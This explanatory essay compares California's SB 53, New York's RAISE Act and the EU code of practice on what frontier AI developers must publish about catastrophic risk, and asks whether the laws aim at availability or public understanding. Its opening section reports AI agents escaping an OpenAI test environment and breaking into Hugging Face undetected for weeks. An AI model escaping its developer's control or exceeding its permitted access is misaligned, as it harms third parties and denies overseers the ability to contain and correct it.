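# Whether frontier AI transparency laws aim at availability or at public understanding

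## What the three instruments make companies publish

Companies that train the most capable AI models know far more about the dangers of those models than the people exposed to them. They choose the tests, run them on versions the public never gets to use, and see the failures first. California, New York and the European Union have responded with rules that lead developers to publish documents online about how they manage the risk of a disaster. The rules are SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York, and the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind chatbots).

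An incident in July 2026 gives some idea of the gap. AI agents, programs that pursue a task on their own, escaped from an OpenAI test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI has confirmed the break-in. California sued in November, and the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control, while for weeks it ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping. The complaint also records OpenAI's claim that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, days later. By that account, even OpenAI did not know enough, and a company can only publish what it has found out. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the AI Act, complained that the EU had heard of the incident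 from a company's blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

Publication may or may not narrow this gap. At a minimum, it achieves availability, which means that anyone who looks for the information can get it, whether or not they can follow it. Public understanding goes much further and means that people without specialist training grasp what a risk is, how large and how uncertain it is, and what the company is doing about it. Usable risk knowledge is information that its readers can find, follow, check and act on, whether they are regulators, virologists or members of the public. People disagree about which of these goals the three instruments are meant to serve.

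### Which models, which companies, which risks

SB 53 and RAISE share their core definitions almost word for word. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses) trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. Thirty thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need five to six weeks to do that much computing. Fine-tuning and other later training count toward the total, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the training into stages.

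A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall on large developers. Compute is a rough stand-in for capability, and revenue for the ability to handle the paperwork. The legislature seems to have known this, since it acknowledged in SB 53's opening findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. Starting in January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions.

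Catastrophic risk has figures too. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release of one, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- The model gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
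- The model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

Harm from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere does not count, and neither does a fall in share prices.

This definition leaves out most of what people worry about with AI, including job losses and biased decisions. It would exclude a chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice to 10,000 people, one at a time, because no single incident would reach the threshold. The definition also doesn't specify how likely a harm must be to count as material, so two companies can both report on "catastrophic risk" while using quite different standards.

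The EU's term, systemic risk, is wider and sets no casualty threshold. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, ties it to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. A risk is systemic if it is specific to such capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model. The impact may come from the model's reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, directs companies to consider examples ranging from major accidents to public mental health, democratic processes, concentration of power and animal welfare. The Commission's shorter list, as given in Xinhua's *EU to expand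 enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), consists of cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. A European summary could therefore cover subjects, such as manipulation, that a Californian one may omit.

### Where each instrument stands

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and in January 2026 it became the first of the two state laws to take effect. California's attorney general and a state senator have already introduced another bill, which would slow AI development with what CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) calls "speed limits".

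New York's legislature passed a first version of RAISE in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after negotiating changes with lawmakers. Those changes came as a chapter amendment, a follow-up statute that revises a law just signed. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment's text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the whole original article and substitutes one that follows SB 53 closely, with the same thresholds.

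RAISE does not require companies to publish anything until it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but New York is nearly ready to administer it. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the attorney general announced an enforcement unit a week later. Illinois has a similar law that starts in 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three states, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

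The EU regulates general-purpose AI models through the AI Act, which is binding, and a voluntary code of practice. Article 53 of the Act sets duties for everyone who provides a general-purpose model, and Article 55 adds duties for the few whose models carry systemic risk. Companies can show compliance with both articles by following the code, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says signatories will have less administrative work and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance by other means. However, the code itself states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

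The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list. A company that does not sign must still comply with Articles 53 and 55, but does not take on the code's commitment to publish summaries.

The duties in the Act have applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not enforce them against providers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office, which supervises these models, has been able to demand documents, order corrections and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office can also evaluate models before release and restrict access to the market. Many news reports from that week mention new "transparency" rules, but the term mostly refers to the duties to label deepfakes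 and to tell users that they are talking to a machine. Those rules have a separate code of practice, with more than 180 signatories, and do not cover what companies publish about catastrophic or systemic risk.

### Who publishes what, and when

Two kinds of document appear in all three instruments. The first is a safety framework, which describes how a company assesses and reduces catastrophic or systemic risk in general. The state laws call it a "frontier AI framework". The second covers a particular model, and is a transparency report in the two states and a public summary of the Model Report in Europe. The Model Report is the full risk report that the AI Office receives.

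| Instrument | Document | Who publishes it | When | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California Legislature | Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | At all times; yearly review; any materially changed version within 30 days, with reasons | The company's approach to ten matters: standards, capability thresholds, mitigations, review before release, outside assessors, updates, security of model weights, incident response, internal governance, risk from internal use |
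| SB 53 | Transparency report, basic part | All frontier developers | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Website, a way to contact the company, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use |
| SB 53 | Transparency report, risk part | Large frontier developers | Same as the basic part | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and other steps under the framework |
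| RAISE, New York State Senate | Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Same as SB 53, from 1 January 2027 | The same ten matters, "in detail" |
| RAISE | Transparency report, both parts | Same division as SB 53 | Same as SB 53, from 1 January 2027 | Same as SB 53 |
| RAISE | List of registered developers | The state office | No set interval; developers refile at least every two years | Which large developers have filed a statement of their identity, addresses and ownership |
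| EU code, Samwald and colleagues | Summary of the safety framework | Signatories whose models carry systemic risk | No fixed date; only if and as far as assessing or reducing systemic risk makes it necessary | A shortened framework, without commercially sensitive details or ones that would weaken safeguards |
| EU code | Summary of the Model Report | Signatories whose models carry systemic risk | Same condition as the framework summary | High-level descriptions of the results of the risk assessment and of the mitigations |

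The basic part of the transparency report contains nothing about danger. A start-up with a frontier model and revenue of $400 million would have to publish a contact address, a release date and a list of languages. It would not have to publish a framework or say anything about catastrophic risk, but any statement it did make about that risk could not be materially false or misleading.

Large developers must publish more, but only as summaries. Neither state prescribes which assessments a company must carry out. In *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, written for the Future of Privacy Forum, Gluck points out that this leaves open how much testing compliance takes. The content of the published summary thus depends on choices the company made when it wrote its framework and designed its tests. A company may include the report in a system card, the long technical document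 that developers already publish with a new model. It may also redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material if it describes and justifies the redactions as far as it can.

The differences between the two states are small. Californian developers describe how they "approach" the ten matters and New York's describe how they "handle" them, a distinction Gluck doubts has much substance. California also encourages disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice, a line New York dropped. Gluck's comparison wrongly includes summaries of the risk from a company's internal use of its models in the published report, whereas both statutes send those to a state office in confidence. The difference that could matter most is that New York's office may add publication requirements by regulation, for instance on what companies disclose after an incident. California's legislature gave its agencies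 no comparable power, so only the New York rows of the table may grow without new legislation.

In Europe, a signatory to the code publishes its summaries only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". On that wording, publication is a means of managing risk, and the signatory is the first to judge whether it is necessary. It need not publish a summary for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model under the code's criteria. The signatory gives the AI Office its full framework within five business days of approving it, and the full Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, with a short grace period in some cases.

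### From available to usable

Availability is easy to confuse with understanding, because a document has to be available before anyone can understand it. *Science as an open enterprise* (2012), by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, distinguishes the two for research data. It sets four conditions for "intelligent openness": information should be accessible, intelligible, assessable and usable. The Royal Society (2014) later explained that intelligible means intelligible to those who wish to scrutinize the data. Assessable means that readers can judge how reliable the data are and how competent the people who produced them are.

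*An intelligently open enterprise* (2012), by a member of the group behind the report, warned that large-scale disclosure cannot usually meet these conditions. Someone has to prepare the data for scrutiny and reuse, and doing it properly costs between 1 and 10% of research funding. The Society had scientists' data in mind, whereas a company has a commercial interest in how its account of its own product reads. If anything, that makes the assessable condition more important here.

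To follow one finding through all four, suppose that a company tests whether its new model helps people plan the production of a biological weapon. (The test and its numbers are invented.) Sixty volunteers with some training in biology each write a plan. Thirty may use the model and the internet, and the other thirty only the internet. Experts mark the plans out of 100, and the average is 42 with the model and 30 without it.

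*Accessible.* On page 143 of a 240-page system card, the company writes that "expert-graded uplift was 1.4x (95% CI 1.1–1.8), below the CBRN-2 threshold". Anyone with a browser can download the file. The finding is available, and it would be available in exactly the same degree if nobody ever reached page 143. (The Royal Society's 2014 list adds a fifth condition, discoverable, for roughly this reason.)

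*Intelligible.* Few readers will know that "uplift" is the improvement that comes from having the model, that "CI" is a confidence interval, or that "CBRN-2" is the company's own label for a level of danger. A version for the general reader might read as follows. People with some biology training wrote better plans with the model, scoring 42 compared with 30 without it. Because the test was small, the true improvement could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. The company had decided to add stronger safeguards if scores doubled, which they did not.

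Even that version leaves out how likely an attack is, which most people would want to know. A score on a written plan does not translate into a probability of more than 50 deaths, and the company may have no good estimate of one. Samwald and colleagues allow for this in the code by invoking the precautionary principle for risks that cannot yet be fully assessed from the data. So a reader who fully understands the finding will learn that the likelihood of an attack is unknown.

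A disclosure is *assessable* if the reader can judge whether to believe it. That depends partly on how long the volunteers had, because a two-hour test reveals little about a determined group with two months. The reader also needs to know whether the volunteers used a version with its safeguards switched off. If they didn't, the score may reflect refusals that a skilled attacker could get around. It matters too whether the experts knew which plans came from which group, and when the company set its threshold. If the company settled on "doubled" after seeing the result, then "below the threshold" carries no information. A reader without training can answer some of these questions indirectly, for example by checking whether an outside laboratory ran the test.

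How *usable* the finding is depends on the reader. An official who plans for epidemics wants the trend. If the previous model scored 1.1 on the same test, help with weapons is rising fast, and screening orders for synthetic DNA becomes more urgent. A regulator wants to compare the result with what the company promised in its framework. A business choosing between two models wants the competitor's figure, which helps only if both companies ran the same test. A resident of Sacramento can write to a legislator, or to the company through the contact mechanism that SB 53 requires, but will need to know what to ask for.

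In this example, the state laws would require the company to publish a summary of the assessment, its result and the extent of outside involvement. The framework would describe the threshold. Neither statute explicitly requires the published summary to include the two hours, the number of volunteers or the state of the safeguards. The European code requires this kind of detail in the Model Report. The company must explain how it ran and scored each test and how the scores compare with human baselines, and it must attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. All of that goes to the AI Office, while the public gets the "high-level" description.

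Availability is only the first of the four conditions. Public understanding means that people without training can understand the finding and how uncertain it is. Usable risk knowledge requires all four conditions, and whether they are met depends on the reader. Page 143 may meet all four for a biosecurity specialist but only the first for nearly everyone else. *The birth of modern science*, an article that takes up the Royal Society's idea, therefore goes too far in claiming that openness in itself has no value. A file that only a hundred people can read is worth having if they do read it and can tell others or act.

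### Three things "aim" can mean

The question of what these laws aim at can be read in three ways, and the answer for the same statute can differ with each reading.

SB 53 opens with sixteen findings that give the California Legislature's reasons for the law. The legislature cites "increased awareness" of frontier AI capabilities, the need to alert "policymakers and the public" to serious risks, and the value of giving the government and the public "timely and accurate information". In a more modest finding, it states that it intends to create more transparency, but that collective safety will also depend on developers taking due care. These declared purposes can have legal force because SB 53 directs courts to construe it liberally "to effectuate its purposes", which gives a judge interpreting an ambiguous phrase a reason to consult the findings.

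The stated purposes vary in quality as evidence of intent. New York's finding about timely and accurate information is California's with a few words changed, so it is weak evidence that New York's legislators considered the matter independently. The RAISE Act's name is weaker evidence still, because the E stands for education but the operative article contains no duty to educate anybody. The European code's two specific objectives are to guide companies in demonstrating compliance and to enable the AI Office to assess it. Under one of its recitals, every commitment is to be interpreted in light of the objective to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The code does not include informing the public among its objectives.

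To see what a law's provisions are built to produce, we can set aside its findings and suppose that every company does everything the text requires, in good faith and on time. Under SB 53, the result would include frameworks and transparency reports on company websites. Compliance would ensure that laypeople understand these documents only if the text requires it. A law can have a sincere purpose but no provision that would achieve it, and it can also reliably produce a benefit not listed in its findings.

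The California Legislature recorded in its findings that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, and the law lets them publish the transparency report in a system card. Anyone drafting those provisions in 2025 could open a system card and see what sort of reader it suited. They could also expect others, such as journalists, researchers and officials, to pass the information on. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, offers a similar reading of SB 53. In its view, the law relies on companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while equipping government bodies to verify the companies' claims. The aim is to produce evidence for future policy. The study traces this approach to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy,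 which the findings of SB 53 cite, so its reading does not rest on hindsight alone. It is still an outside interpretation, published a year after the law passed, and some of the contributors have since gone to work for Anthropic and OpenAI.

Expectation is the hardest of the three to establish because it concerns what people had in mind, and a legislator who voted for the system card clause may never have opened a system card. It is also easy to mistake for purpose. Someone who expects only specialists to read a document may still hope it will benefit the public, just as most people benefit from audited company accounts without reading any. The provisions are the best guide to what a reader in Sacramento or Albany will get. The declared purposes matter more when a court or an agency has to decide what an unclear provision requires.

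## The view that the laws ask only for availability

A legislature that wants people to understand a document has two obvious tools. It can name the people, or it can set a standard of clarity for the writing. Without either, a company may write for whichever reader suits it, and nobody can prove that it wrote too obscurely. The view that the three instruments ask only for availability rests on the absence of both tools:

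1. A law whose provisions aim at public understanding names the reader who is to understand, or sets a standard of clarity.
2. SB 53, RAISE and the EU code do neither for the documents that companies publish.
3. So their provisions do not aim at public understanding.
4. What the provisions do secure is that certain documents are online by a certain time, which is availability.

The laws mostly do not specify an intended reader or a standard of clarity, as anyone can check by reading them. It is much less certain that a law must specify either to aim at public understanding. Lawmakers may expect journalists to explain the disclosures, or they may have expert readers in mind. The argument is therefore stronger as a claim about what full compliance would produce than as a claim about what legislators hoped for.

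### "Clearly and conspicuously"

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its safety framework. "Clearly and conspicuously" modifies "publish". If the California Legislature had wanted clear prose, it could have put "clearly" before "write". The most obvious way to break the rule is to hide the framework, such as behind a login or under four layers of menus. The same "clearly and conspicuously" wording applies to modified frameworks and transparency reports, and New York copied it in all three places. California's act defines twelve terms and New York's defines sixteen, but neither defines this phrase.

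In consumer law, however, the phrase often means more. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising in the United States, defines a clear and conspicuous disclosure in its endorsement guides, revised in 2023, as one that is difficult to miss and that ordinary consumers can easily understand. The FTC's financial privacy rule also requires a notice to be reasonably understandable, and recommends short sentences, everyday words and the active voice. If a court read SB 53 the same way, a company that published an impenetrable framework would break the law even if its home page linked to it. Courts also try to interpret statutes so that no word is redundant, which supports this reading, because "clearly" would be redundant if it meant the same as "conspicuously".

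Other California statutes, however, suggest that "clear" does not by itself mean understandable. The state's law on automatic subscription renewals defines "clear and conspicuous" almost entirely by appearance: larger type, a contrasting font or color, or marks that set the text off. It mentions understanding only for audio disclosures. The California AI Transparency Act of 2024, which sits in the chapter of the Business and Professions Code directly before SB 53, is stronger evidence. It requires labels on AI-generated images, video and audio to be clear, conspicuous, appropriate for the medium and "understandable to a reasonable person". Those last words would be redundant if "clear" already meant understandable, and the legislature did not include them in SB 53 a year later.

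The FTC's meaning would also be awkward to apply to a framework. The agency wrote its endorsement guides for short disclosures to whoever sees an advertisement, such as a note that a reviewer got the product free. A framework deals with technical matters such as the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Whether such a document is easily understandable depends on who is reading it, and neither state has specified the reader.

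So in California the phrase probably concerns visibility, though a judge who gave weight to the instruction to construe SB 53 liberally might disagree. In New York, the new state office might settle the question without a judge, because the New York State Senate's text lets it adopt rules to implement the act, and one of those rules could define the phrase as the FTC does. The office's express power over further publication is less likely to help, since it covers additional information rather than plainer language.

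### Seven items, in a document of any length

Every frontier developer must publish the basic part of the transparency report, so it is the closest thing in either state law to a message for the general public. This part leaves out risk, so a company could write it in forty words that anyone can follow: its website, a contact form, a release date, "English, Spanish and Japanese", "text and images", "research and coding", and "no users under 18".

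One of the seven items requires the company to publish its website's address on that same website. A visitor learns nothing new from this, but the address is useful in a record that others will copy into archives and databases. The contact mechanism, the only item that mentions a person, must enable "a natural person" to communicate with the company. Someone who has read the report may well have questions, but neither state requires the company to answer them.

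Large developers may also put their risk summaries in a system card. A developer that publishes the required information "as part of a larger document" "shall be deemed in compliance with the applicable paragraph". Neither state sets a maximum length or requires a heading, an index entry or a page reference. The rule also covers the paragraph that requires developers to publish the report clearly and conspicuously. Read literally, it lets a company meet that duty by placing the information anywhere in a 240-page card, however hard the passage is to find. This may go further than the drafters intended. A court might reject that reading and require the card itself to be easy to find, but readers would still have to find the relevant page within it.

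The rule does not apply to frameworks. If a court ever gives "clearly" independent legal effect, it will probably do so in a case about a framework.

In *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), its analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned legislators that system cards vary widely in detail and depth, which can create a false impression that some models are safer than others. Yet the committee also reported that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". Legislators may have accepted system cards because companies were already writing them and a second document would have meant more paperwork, but a lay reader would have needed a second, shorter document.

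### More detail is not more clarity

An earlier draft of California's bill, included in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), required more of developers, who had to publish a protocol describing "in specific detail" how they test for catastrophic risk. By 5 September 2025, the protocol had become a framework describing how the developer "approaches" testing and other matters. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this change, along with simpler disclosure requirements, among those that answered opponents' concerns. According to its summary, developers must explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. Because of the word "whether", a company that used no outside assessors could apparently comply by disclosing that it used none.

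This history supports the availability view less than it seems to. "In specific detail" is a standard of completeness. It would have given a biosecurity specialist more useful information, but it would also have given a lay reader more to get through. The same is true of New York's requirement that developers describe their practices "in detail". The requirements for clarity did not change, since the earlier draft already contained "clearly and conspicuously publish" and, as far as CalMatters' digests of it show, nothing about plain language. Legislators seem to have argued about how much companies should disclose, and there is no sign that they considered a standard of clarity and rejected it.

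Each state law mentions plain style only once, when it requires a report of a critical safety incident to include "a short and plain statement" of what happened. Those reports go to a state office, and both states exempt them from their public records laws, so the public cannot obtain them through a records request.

The request for a "short and plain statement" in incident reports supports the availability view, though perhaps less than it first appears. The phrase also appears in the federal rules of civil procedure, under which a lawsuit begins with a short and plain statement of the claim. Members of the public may file incident reports too, so the wording may be meant to spare the writer effort rather than to help the reader. The Assembly committee quoted the phrase correctly in one place but paraphrased it in another as "a detailed description of the event", so it can hardly have given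 plainness much weight. Still, the drafters had a simple standard available and did not use it for anything that companies publish.

### Publication as a safety measure

The European code is a separate case because its Measure 10.2 requires publication only if it is needed to manage systemic risk. Publication may be needed when a firm that builds hospital software on a model has to know where the safeguards fail, or when outside researchers could spot a flaw in a test that the company missed. But if a private notice to business customers would be enough, a signatory could argue that it has no obligation to tell the public.

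Samwald and colleagues also exempt models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". For a new model to qualify, the company must not foresee any materially different way the model could cause the harm. The model must also score no higher on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or small gains that don't materially raise the risk. Finally, the company must not know of any other difference, such as in design or safeguards, that would foreseeably make the model materially more dangerous. The reference model may be one that was on the market before the code came out in July 2025, if the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

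The exemption is sensible for managing risk, since a model that adds no danger gives a company little new to assess, but it is strange for informing people. Suppose a company released model A in early 2025, before the code existed, and releases model B, equally capable but cheaper, in 2027. B needs no public summary because it is no more dangerous than A, and A never needed one. Someone who wants to know what B could do in the wrong hands may find nothing to read. The exemption will rarely cover a company's most capable new model, which usually outscores its predecessors, and the company can omit the summary of its framework only if all its models qualify. The exemption will mostly affect smaller and cheaper models, which may well have the most users.

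The code mentions laypeople as a source of information. Companies may use interviews with laypeople, surveys and community consultations to find out how models affect people. The code also gives understanding as a reason for attaching test samples to the Model Report, but its rule on the public summary does not mention understanding.

Yet Measure 10.2 also fits the availability view poorly. It requires publication only where this is necessary to mitigate a risk, and a signatory that publishes a summary its readers cannot use has not met that requirement. The hospital software firm, for example, must be able to act on what it reads. In such cases the measure implies a standard of usefulness, which depends on the risk and on who can reduce it. Otherwise, it does not guarantee even availability. The argument from missing readers and standards therefore applies only to the California and New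 York laws.

### The comparison with training-data laws

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, examine laws that make developers describe their training data, mainly California's AB 2013 and the EU AI Act. They criticize these laws but regard transparency as crucial for accountability. One of them, Rishi Bommasani, also co-wrote the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, on which SB 53 draws. They compare the wording of the laws with their goals and with earlier research on disclosure, but do not test what readers understand. They find three gaps, which apply to catastrophic risk to different degrees.

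The *specification gap* lies between a law's goal and the disclosure that would achieve it. A woman who wants to know whether a company trained a model on her likeness needs a way to query the training data. The laws give her only a general description of the datasets, which cannot answer her question. For people to understand how large a catastrophic risk is, companies would have to publish an estimate of its probability and severity, including the uncertainty, in words that laypeople can follow. The two states require only summaries of whatever assessments the company has carried out under its own framework. The European code does require an estimate of probability and severity, but it accepts "moderate" as an estimate, and the Model Report that contains it goes to the AI Office.

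In one respect, the omission is harder to excuse here than for training data. Letting people query a dataset is costly and may expose trade secrets, but a frontier developer could publish a page in plain language at very little cost.

But a specification gap exists only in relation to a goal. If California wanted only availability, SB 53 has no gap, because it specifies exactly that. Shen and colleagues start from the goals and conclude that the required disclosures fall short of them, while those who hold the availability view infer from the same disclosures that the goal must have been smaller. The wording of the duties fits both conclusions equally well, so choosing between them requires other evidence of the goal, such as the legislative findings.

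The *enforcement gap* is the difference between what a law requires and what companies do. Shen and colleagues illustrate it with American nutrition labels. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped doing such checks, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. AB 2013 names no enforcement agency, and the state law that would probably apply caps penalties at $2,500 per violation.

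Much of this does not carry over. Under both SB 53 and RAISE, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, and in New York up to $3 million for a repeat violation. New York also charges large developers for the cost of running its office, which should ease the shortage of resources that Shen and colleagues describe elsewhere. But enforcement will still tend to focus on availability, whatever the legislators wanted, because availability is the easiest thing to check. An official can confirm in a minute that a report is online, but checking its results means repeating the tests, perhaps on a version of the model without safeguards. Clarity is even harder to check, because a prosecutor who thought a report unreadable would have no measure of readability to bring to court.

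There is an *impact gap* when a disclosure is adequate and the law is enforceable, but neither public understanding nor company conduct improves. Shen and colleagues note that in federal home loans, 50 different disclosure forms overwhelm borrowers and do not curb predatory lending. System cards pose the same problem of overload. Labels also rely on consumer choice, as when a shopper who understands a nutrition label buys a healthier cereal. Consumer choice can do little about catastrophic risk. Someone who learns that a chatbot could help a terrorist make a weapon gains no protection by switching to a competitor, since an attack would not spare the competitor's customers. To reduce that risk, people would have to act as voters or through organizations.

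Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosure rules for intermediaries, such as journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can turn complex documents into something the public can use. A legislature that followed this advice would care about public understanding but would have no reason to require that disclosures be clear to laypeople. This makes the absence of such a requirement from SB 53 and RAISE much weaker evidence that the laws require only availability.

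### Whether a summary implies a reader

Both states require companies to publish summaries of their risk assessments. If the legislatures had wanted only to put documents on the record, they could have required the full assessments, with redactions where necessary. A summary is for someone who will not read the whole document, so the legislatures seem to have had readers in mind.

A summary is written for a reader, but not necessarily a lay reader. Company boards and scientists get summaries too. SB 53 also uses the word for the confidential reports on internal use that large developers send to California's Office of Emergency Services. Courts usually assume that a word keeps its meaning within a statute, so "summaries" in the rules on the transparency report cannot by itself mean summaries for the general public. In Europe, companies produce the "summarised version" partly by removing sensitive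 details, which doesn't make the rest of the report less technical.

The duty to justify material changes to a framework is better evidence, since a justification makes sense only if somebody might disagree with it. The ban on misleading statements also presupposes a reader who could form a false belief. These duties require more than availability. A company that posted a table of scores without saying what it had tested would have published something, but would not have summarized an assessment or justified a decision. But the ban does not require that laypeople understand a document, since someone who understands nothing in it has not been misled by it. The two state laws thus require documents that some competent reader could follow, and let the company decide how competent that reader has to be.

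## The view that the laws aim at an informed public

The findings at the start of SB 53 suggest that the law aims at an informed public, whereas the case for availability relies on the act's duties. In five of the sixteen findings, the California Legislature connects information about AI with the public. It wants to raise awareness, alert the public and give it timely and accurate information, and it names "public-facing information sharing" as a key way to increase transparency. Legislators who only wanted documents to be available would have had no reason to include these statements.

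The use of company websites points the same way. California has a separate channel for telling officials alone, since large developers send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risk from their internal use of models. The legislature could have sent frameworks and transparency reports through that channel too. Instead it had companies put them where anyone can open them, presumably because it wanted people outside government to learn something. (Those people might be virologists and reporters, though, rather than residents of Sacramento.)

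The duty to give reasons also fits this view. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Suppose a company withdraws a promise to have an outside laboratory test every new model for help with biological weapons, and explains that no qualified laboratory was free before the launch date. A reader who doesn't understand the framework's thresholds can still understand that explanation and decide whether it is good enough. These justifications may be the most readable thing that SB 53 produces. But a company could easily make them vague, because the legislature set no standard for them, and "we have aligned our approach with current best practice" might well pass. The European code, by Samwald and colleagues, has a weaker counterpart. It requires signatories to keep a changelog of how and why they updated their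 framework, but the public sees it only if the company includes it in a published summary.

SB 53 even lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. The reporting form must cover why an incident qualifies as one, so they would need to know, for instance, that the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. However, the legislature doesn't seem to have relied on the public much, since the office is required to review only the reports from developers.

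### Awareness, alerts and trust

None of the findings mentions understanding. Awareness requires much less than understanding does, since most people are aware that a faulty gas boiler can poison them, but few could explain how. "Timely" and "accurate" describe the information rather than how well a reader understands it, so a table of test scores can be both even if the reader can't interpret it.

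"Alert" is the most demanding of the words, because a warning that people cannot understand does not alert them. If the legislature meant the word seriously, a system card that hardly anyone can follow defeats one of the legislature's purposes. But people can be alerted to a serious risk without learning how large or how uncertain it is, and public understanding includes both. The finding also describes a need for legislation that alerts people, but it does not specify that companies' own documents should do so. A yearly state report on incidents might be enough.

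In its finding about awareness, the legislature treats awareness as a means to public trust in AI. It found that trust would benefit if people had access to information and knew more about what the models can do. But people can trust things they do not understand. Airline passengers, for example, trust aircraft because they believe that somebody competent inspects them. Understanding can also reduce trust. A person who learns that nobody can estimate the likelihood of an AI-assisted attack may reasonably trust the industry less. The legislature seems to have assumed that information and trust would rise together, but that happens only if the information is reassuring.

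Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, also put trust first. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a press release of 9 July 2025, he presented the publication duties as a way to turn companies' voluntary commitments into law, "boost trust and accountability" and create a level playing field. California courts give little weight to one legislator's statements about a bill, but here his statements agree with the findings. On this evidence, the legislature wanted the public to know more, mainly for the sake of trust and accountability, and had a fairly modest idea of how much people would need to know.

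### What the legislature took from the California Report

Much of this language can be traced to a working group's report on how to govern frontier AI, published on 17 June 2025. Newsom had asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to lead the study in September 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and much stricter bill by Wiener. When the report came out, SB 53 was a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and the Senate had already passed it 37–0. Wiener added the transparency duties three weeks later.

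Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) write in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that AI companies have not settled on norms for what to disclose, and that there is "systemic opacity in key areas", such as safety practices and testing before release. They would first require companies to publish information about their systems, under clear standards set by policymakers, so that consumers, the public and future policymakers could make better-informed decisions. Since companies may be mistaken or dishonest about their own products, an independent party would also have to verify what they publish. The working group called this approach "trust but verify".

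The working group's main historical example is tobacco. Cigarette companies knew that smoking causes lung cancer and hid it, so the group wanted AI companies to disclose their internal research on risk. However, in the passage that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted to legislators, the group names "policymakers and external experts" as the readers. The committee added that "decision-makers" need to understand the harms that models could cause. Neither mentions the general public there, which is odd because smokers were the people who most needed the tobacco companies' research.

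The comparison with smoking also gives the informed-public view less support than it seems to. Disclosure solved the problem of concealment there because anyone can understand that smoking causes lung cancer, and a smoker can act on that by quitting. The risks of frontier AI can't be stated so simply, and the companies may not know them either. Releasing what the companies do know would end the concealment, but most people would understand little more than they do now.

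Bommasani and colleagues did consider public opinion, citing a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 48% described themselves as worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% as optimistic or excited. They suggest that good policy can "assuage the concerns" of the most worried. That might mean making AI safer, which would be hard to object to, but reducing people's worry is a different aim from helping them work out how worried to be.

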